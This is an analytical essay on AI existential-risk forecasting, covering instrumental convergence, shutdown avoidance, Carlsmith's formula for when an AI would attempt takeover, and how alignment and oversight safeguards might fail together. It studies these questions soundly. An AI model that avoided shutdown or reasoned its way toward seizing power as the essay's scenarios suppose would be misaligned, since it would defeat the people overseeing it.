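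An AI would need very distorted values to accept disempowering humanity for the sake of its goals. Thorstad grants that training often produces somewhat wrong goals. One program was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. But he argues that the known examples involve simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

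He then turns to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in a certain class of models, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open. For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of two spots it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the agent avoids shutting down.

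Thorstad replies with a thought experiment, Dreamland, which replaces shutdown with a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If there are six of these and two spots in the room, the highest reward is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the arrangements, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would willingly count sheep forever. If a defender objects that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is little evidence of what agents want, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

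His other objections are that avoiding shutdown is a long way from overthrowing humanity, and that counting possible rewards is little evidence of which rewards an agent actually has. He could commit many crimes against an old lady crossing the road and help her in only one way, but that doesn't make him likely to commit a crime. Garfinkel makes a similar point in his review, using a toy car that learns from human feedback to keep its engine off. Giving the car finer speed settings greatly increases the number of things it could do with the engine on, but training it to keep the engine off is as easy as before.

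### Whether this is doubt about correlation

Thorstad drops the conditions from Carlsmith's premises, noting the change in a footnote without giving a reason. This doesn't weaken his argument, because he doesn't multiply probabilities and claims only that the usual support for two premises is too weak. Anyone who wants to include his doubts in an estimate has to restore the conditions and ask how likely APS systems are to seek catastrophic amounts of power, given that people have built them and have reasons to use them.

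Whether capable AI systems would seek power is a separate question from whether capability, planning and awareness go together. Someone could be certain that every capable system will plan and understand power, and still agree with Thorstad that few of them would want to rule the world. With a combined 90% for the first two premises, Carlsmith's figures for the later premises give a total of 8.9%. A forecaster partly persuaded by Thorstad might lower alignment difficulty from 40% to 25% and damage from 65% to 50%, which gives 4.3%.

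Part of his argument does involve a correlation, but one between capability and good behaviour. He expects AI systems' goals to go less badly wrong as the systems learn from more of human knowledge and meet a wider range of situations. If he is right, assuming that systems are highly capable should lower the probability that alignment is difficult, much as Carlsmith's reviewer David Wallace suggested for different reasons.

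Multiplying Carlsmith's total by a separate probability that instrumental convergence is true would be a mistake, because it would count much of the same doubt twice. A probability of 50%, for example, would halve the estimate to 2.6%. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty already leaves a 60% chance that safe systems are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. He wrote that training strongly against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and he named instrumental convergence as one of the places where his concepts were most likely to mislead. Thorstad shows only that certain arguments fail to establish instrumental convergence, and a forecaster may have other reasons to think it fairly likely.

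### The reply from easy takeover

An objection Carlsmith made in 2021 applies to Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. A capable system will probably understand what people want, because understanding people is useful. The hard part is making it pursue what people want as an end in itself. GPT-4o's refusal shows that it knows the right answer, but a badly motivated system would know that too.

In the later essay, Carlsmith partly concedes the main point. He says that he had left instrumental convergence too vague, and that some incentive to seek power is not enough, because an AI has to prefer its best plan for seizing power to the best alternative, all things considered. His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million from her company but would have to break her moral rules and go on the run, and might get caught.

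His description can be turned into a rough formula. If p is the chance of success, the AI tries to seize power when

p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

where A is how much it values the power, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, F is the value it puts on failing, and S is how satisfied it would be without trying. The numbers below are illustrative, with F set at zero.

| Agent | S | A | I | p | Value of trying | Result |
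|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has scruples, even odds | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50% | 30 | Does not try |
| Has the same scruples, near-certain success | 50 | 80 | 20 | 99% | 59 | Tries |
| Barely wants power, good odds | 50 | 51 | 0 | 90% | 46 | Does not try |
| Barely wants power, near-certain success | 50 | 51 | 0 | 99% | 50.5 | Tries |
| Dislikes ruling, near-certain success | 50 | 40 | 0 | 99% | 40 | Does not try |

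Thorstad's scruples would stop him from robbing a bank even if he were sure to get away with it. An AI that could take over easily and in many different ways might find a route that its scruples allowed, so *I* would be close to zero. It would also have little to fear from failure. Even a very slight preference for power would then be enough, without the strong version of instrumental convergence that Thorstad demands. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) supports part of this reply, concluding that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

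Thorstad can defend his position on the last row of the table. Most people find the prospect of world domination unappealing, and if training reliably gives AI systems the same attitude, the ease of takeover doesn't make them more likely to attempt it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* allows that an AI might also decline an easy takeover for other reasons. It might care about something that it would have to neglect during the takeover, as a parent might refuse to leave the family for a month to guarantee a single paperclip. Or it might be able to seize the world only by ruining it in the struggle.

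The reply also depends on an extreme level of capability, far beyond beating the best humans at one important task. Suppose the last four premises multiply to 40% in futures where some system could take over easily, and to 2% in other futures with APS systems, where Thorstad's doubts apply in full. If the easy-takeover futures have a weight of 20%, the average is

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 9.6%

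which is close to Carlsmith's 9.9%. If they have a weight of 5%, the average is 3.9%. With 90% for the first two premises, the estimates of catastrophe are 8.6% and 3.5%. Two forecasters could agree about planning, awareness and the motives of AI systems and still be this far apart, because one of them thinks it four times as likely that some system will gain an overwhelming advantage.

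## Estimates that multiply the ways humanity could survive

A forecaster can also start from the things that could prevent a catastrophe, estimate the probability that each one fails, and multiply. Bentham's Bulldog reached 2.6% this way, and the forecaster who listed eleven reasons for optimism reached 42.22%. The arithmetic is the same as for Carlsmith's premises, because a catastrophe happens only if every safeguard fails. But thinking about what could go right may lead the forecaster to notice different things.

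Suppose there are four safeguards and each has a 50% chance of failing. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 6.25%

If the safeguards always fail together, the estimate is 50%, eight times as high as if they fail independently. Correlation among capability, planning and awareness could raise the first illustrative estimate by at most 56%, and the late-2026 one by at most 9%. Correlation among safeguards can raise an estimate more because their failure is much less certain than AI having those three properties.

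### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four main ways in which humanity could survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
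- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

These estimates cover the next few thousand years and include misuse by terrorists, whereas Carlsmith's 5% covers only unintended power-seeking by 2070. They count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy, but not the mere loss of political control to machines. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with his.

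They think each story faces serious difficulties. A technical plateau has to hold even if AI systems start improving AI, and millions of human-level systems might be dangerous without superintelligence. A ban needs every country to agree, though each would gain by continuing to develop AI. Alignment has to survive competition for resources. A harmless but useless AI, such as one that flew off into space, would not end the danger, because companies would go back to building systems they could use.

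Oversight depends on inspectors, switches and software that sometimes fail. Small risks of failure add up over thousands of years, as in Harms's example of surviving superintelligence year by year.

Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary forecasters. Each figure a forecaster gives is the chance that one survival story succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed.

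| Story | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still think alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens, or their estimate of the risk won't fall below 5%.

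Two of their other figures are mistaken. They write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. They also put the risk for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5% and 25%, at 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316.

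The link between capability and planning matters for the technical plateau because its defenders sometimes argue that planning cannot come from scaling. If a plateau means that no AI system ever has all three APS properties, the late-2026 probabilities give an 87.5% to 95% chance that this safeguard fails, depending on the correlation among the properties. If the other three safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the risk of catastrophe is between 10.9% and 11.9%.

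### How the stories depend on each other

Cappelen and his colleagues handle dependence as Carlsmith does, by making each probability conditional on the earlier failures. This is correct, but the forecaster must still work out what those failures imply. Cappelen and his colleagues call the difficulties facing the stories "structurally independent", but acknowledge that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. For example, an AI system in conflict with humanity over resources is harder both to align and to control.

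The failure of one safeguard can also make another less likely to fail. Cappelen and his colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because oversight works and no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If oversight and a ban each fail half the time, but the ban fails only 30% of the time once oversight has visibly failed, both fail with a probability of 15%, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

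Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the risk is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25% because the survival stories are related. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and Grossi assumes that this works only if the AI overseers are aligned, so if alignment fails, this kind of oversight fails too.

Grossi divides oversight into two equally likely kinds, one that relies on aligned AI and one that doesn't. Only the second can still succeed after alignment fails, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%:

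0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase in risk, but it is 50%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, which works by banning powerful AI, so it has already failed if the ban has failed. This leaves only a third of the original 50% chance that oversight succeeds, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The correction is right if someone's 50% describes oversight in general. But Cappelen and his colleagues ask people to assume that alignment has failed when they choose this number. For anyone who did so, the correction is wrong because it subtracts the same methods twice.

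The size of the correction also depends on how Grossi divides oversight into kinds. If he split the methods that need neither alignment nor a ban into human inspection and hardware switches, there would be four equally likely kinds. Two of them could still work, and the risk would go back to 9.4%. He notes that giving equal probabilities to unfamiliar options is controversial.

His assumption about AI overseers may also be too strong. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mentioned research on using aligned weaker AI systems to check stronger ones. If that works, aligned overseers could exist even when the most powerful systems are misaligned.

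Grossi also describes how a failed ban could make oversight worse. A frightening accident might lead governments to cut research funding, yet powerful AI could still arrive, mostly through AI systems improving themselves. Human researchers would then understand it less well than if they had continued their work. He compares this with nuclear power, where he thinks accidents slowed work on safer reactors.

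Take a world without a technical plateau, where alignment and oversight each fail half the time if nobody tries for a ban. The risk is 25%. If governments try, with a 20% chance of success, and a failed attempt raises the failure rate of oversight to 60%, the risk is

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 24%

The governments' attempt barely reduces the risk. If the failure rate rose to 65%, the risk would be 26%, higher than if governments had not tried.

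### Rapid scaling as a common cause

Rapid scaling could undermine several paths to survival at once. It would make a technical plateau less likely and leave less time for governments to agree on a ban and for researchers to solve alignment. New capabilities might also appear faster than people could learn to monitor them.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that scaling is rapid, and that each of the four safeguards is more likely to fail if it is. In the table, each safeguard's overall failure rate stays at 50%, and nothing else links their failures.

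| Each safeguard fails if scaling is rapid | Each fails if it is not | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| 65% | 35% | 9.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 20.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the third row, the chance of failure rises from 50% for the first safeguard to 68%, 76% and 79% for the next three, because each failure is evidence that scaling is rapid. A forecaster who writes 50% in every row of the survival table is making a strong claim about oversight, since in this example a safeguard that works half the time overall works only about a fifth of the time when the other three have failed.

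Rapid scaling need not weaken every safeguard, since capable AI could speed up safety research. Two of the critics, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, suggested that fast automation might cause enough social unrest to lead to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because they know of no good example of labour unrest permanently stopping automation in an industry, and because AI becomes harder to remove as more people use it.

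Carlsmith raised a different doubt in his written exchange with Soares about the 2021 report. He thought the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. But whether researchers solve alignment in time does depend on how soon advanced AI arrives. Carlsmith thought correlated errors were a more likely link between such premises. For example, if Yudkowsky was right about one of them, he would be more likely to be right about the rest.

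### Stories that are missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a list of survival stories gives an upper limit on the risk, because the forecaster may have overlooked some way of surviving. A list of premises for catastrophe gives a lower limit, as Carlsmith said of his own list. Dung recommends making both estimates. If the lower limit is above the upper one, at least one of them is wrong.

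His example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and his colleagues agree to add it as a fifth story, but doubt that using their list leads to a large overestimate of the risk. They compare listing the stories to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has thought of illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away.

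Grossi shows how the estimated risk changes when a forecaster assigns a probability to unknown stories. Adding one catch-all story with a 50% chance of success halves the estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the estimate falls to 0.39%. It falls even though the world has not become safer, which is the same weakness that critics find in long lists of premises.

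Multiplying the failure probabilities of a list of survival stories gives an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe only if each probability is conditioned on the earlier stories having failed. If rapid scaling links the safeguards as in the third row of the table above, a forecaster who assumes independence gets 6.25% when the risk is 20.6%. A story missing from the list would offset that error only if it worked most of the time.

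Kate Vredenburgh, another philosopher who commented on the paper, questions whether one success is enough. She notes that financial crises develop gradually, as connected banks lose their ability to absorb shocks. Widespread use of AI could weaken institutions in the same way even if no system became extremely powerful, so a technical plateau might not end the danger. Cappelen and his colleagues reply that a world in which weaker AI slowly causes extinction wouldn't count as a technical plateau under their definition. A forecaster who accepts this definition has to give the plateau a lower probability to account for such worlds.

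### When survival needs several things to go right

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objects to the choice of which outcome to break into a list of requirements. People who want to look reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50%. Multiplying those probabilities gives about 1.6% for six premises, as in Silver's forecast, and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method.

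Carlsmith's positively worded version doesn't answer this complaint, because it lists ways in which things could turn out fine, any one of which is enough. With a 50% chance at each of six steps, that list gives a 63 in 64 chance of safety. Soares wanted to see a list of things that all have to go right, such as:

- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy
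- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it

Someone trying to sound suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 77% using Carlsmith's three-premise version and 69% when he quickly filled in the six-premise version. He took the gap as a sign that he, too, had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

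Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, made a similar complaint with an analogy from strategy board games. Good players aim for positions from which they are likely to win. Similarly, Lifland thought forecasters should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to imagine one system or group of systems and ask whether it would succeed.

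If ten developers each have a 90% chance of never releasing such a system, and their successes are independent, the chance that none of them releases one is about 35%. If they all rely on the same safety method, which works either for all of them or for none, the chance is 90%. When survival requires every developer to succeed, positive correlation between their successes makes survival more likely.

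Carlsmith agreed that reaching a state in which nobody deploys such systems is important, but thought a broader notion of "win states" would bring in too much else, such as humans misusing aligned AI. His main reply to Soares was that survival doesn't require all three conditions. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a not very competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The 22.5% leaves out every future in which humanity survives without meeting all three conditions, and it rises quickly once those futures are included.

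| Chance of survival if at least one condition is missing | Total chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 46% |
| 50% | 61% |

Carlsmith's 5.1% also leaves out futures in which catastrophe happens even though one of his premises is false. The two products can therefore both be correct. Together they cover only 27.6% of possible futures, and neither determines what happens in the other 72.4%.

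Some survival conditions are necessary, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Carlsmith thinks we need to work out how many separate things an outcome requires. Being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, requires several unlikely events, so multiplying is the right way to estimate its probability. When one factor affects several premises, he thinks a good argument should make that factor its own premise.

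The structure of a forecast can matter more than its numbers. Suppose humanity survives if it bans powerful AI, or if researchers solve alignment and every developer uses the solution. The probabilities are 20% for a ban, 50% for a solution if there is no ban, and 60% for universal use of the solution. The chance of survival is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 44%

and the risk is 56%. A forecaster who treated the three as separate safeguards, any of which was enough, would get a risk of 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 16%. One who treated all three as necessary would get 94%.

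### Why uncertainty seems to help in one framing and hurt in the other

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses wider ranges for Carlsmith's premises, which cuts the median risk estimate from 5% to about 0.75%. Using wider ranges for a list of survival conditions makes catastrophe look more likely instead.

If the forecaster is unsure how reliable the four safeguards are, and each one's failure rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others, the median risk falls from 6.25% to 2.6%. If survival instead needs four things to go right, with the same uncertainty about each one's success rate, the median chance of survival falls to 2.6%, so the median risk rises from 93.75% to 97.4%.

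| | Risk if any one safeguard is enough | Risk if all four conditions are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Every probability is exactly 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Uncertain and independent, median | 2.6% | 97.4% |
| Uncertain and independent, mean | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Uncertain and always in the same direction, mean | 20.6% | 79.4% |

As before, independent uncertainty about each condition leaves the mean unchanged, whether the estimate multiplies the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival. The median moves towards the outcome that doesn't require every condition on the list, which is survival in the first case and catastrophe in the second. Inferring that the risk is probably low because we are very uncertain is therefore the same mistake as inferring that it is probably high.

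If the errors always go in the same direction, the results of the two framings move closer together, from 6.25% and 93.75% to 20.6% and 79.4%. The rest of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether one success is enough, and accounting for uncertainty in the numbers does not resolve it.

### Lists of routes to disaster

Critics of long multiplications often say the case for danger is disjunctive, meaning that any of several things could cause a catastrophe. The EA Forum classes a later model by Soares as disjunctive. Listing routes to catastrophe can inflate an estimate, just as listing stages can deflate it. TFD pointed this out about routes that exclude one another. Routes that can occur together add the problem of overlap.

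Suppose there are six routes to catastrophe, each with a 20% probability. If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all six is 0.80⁶, or about 26%, so the chance that at least one happens is 74%. If a single cause, such as a misaligned system with an overwhelming advantage, would lead to all six, and none could happen without it, the chance is 20%.

To avoid counting the same futures twice, a forecaster can count each route only where the earlier ones haven't already led to disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula of this kind:

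P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that an aligned system still causes disaster because people can't correct it. If the overall chance of takeover is 40%, p₃ is 60% and p₄ is 50%, misaligned systems contribute 24% and aligned ones 8%, for a total of 32%. Leaving out the factor (1 − p₃) would give 44%, more than the 40% chance of takeover.
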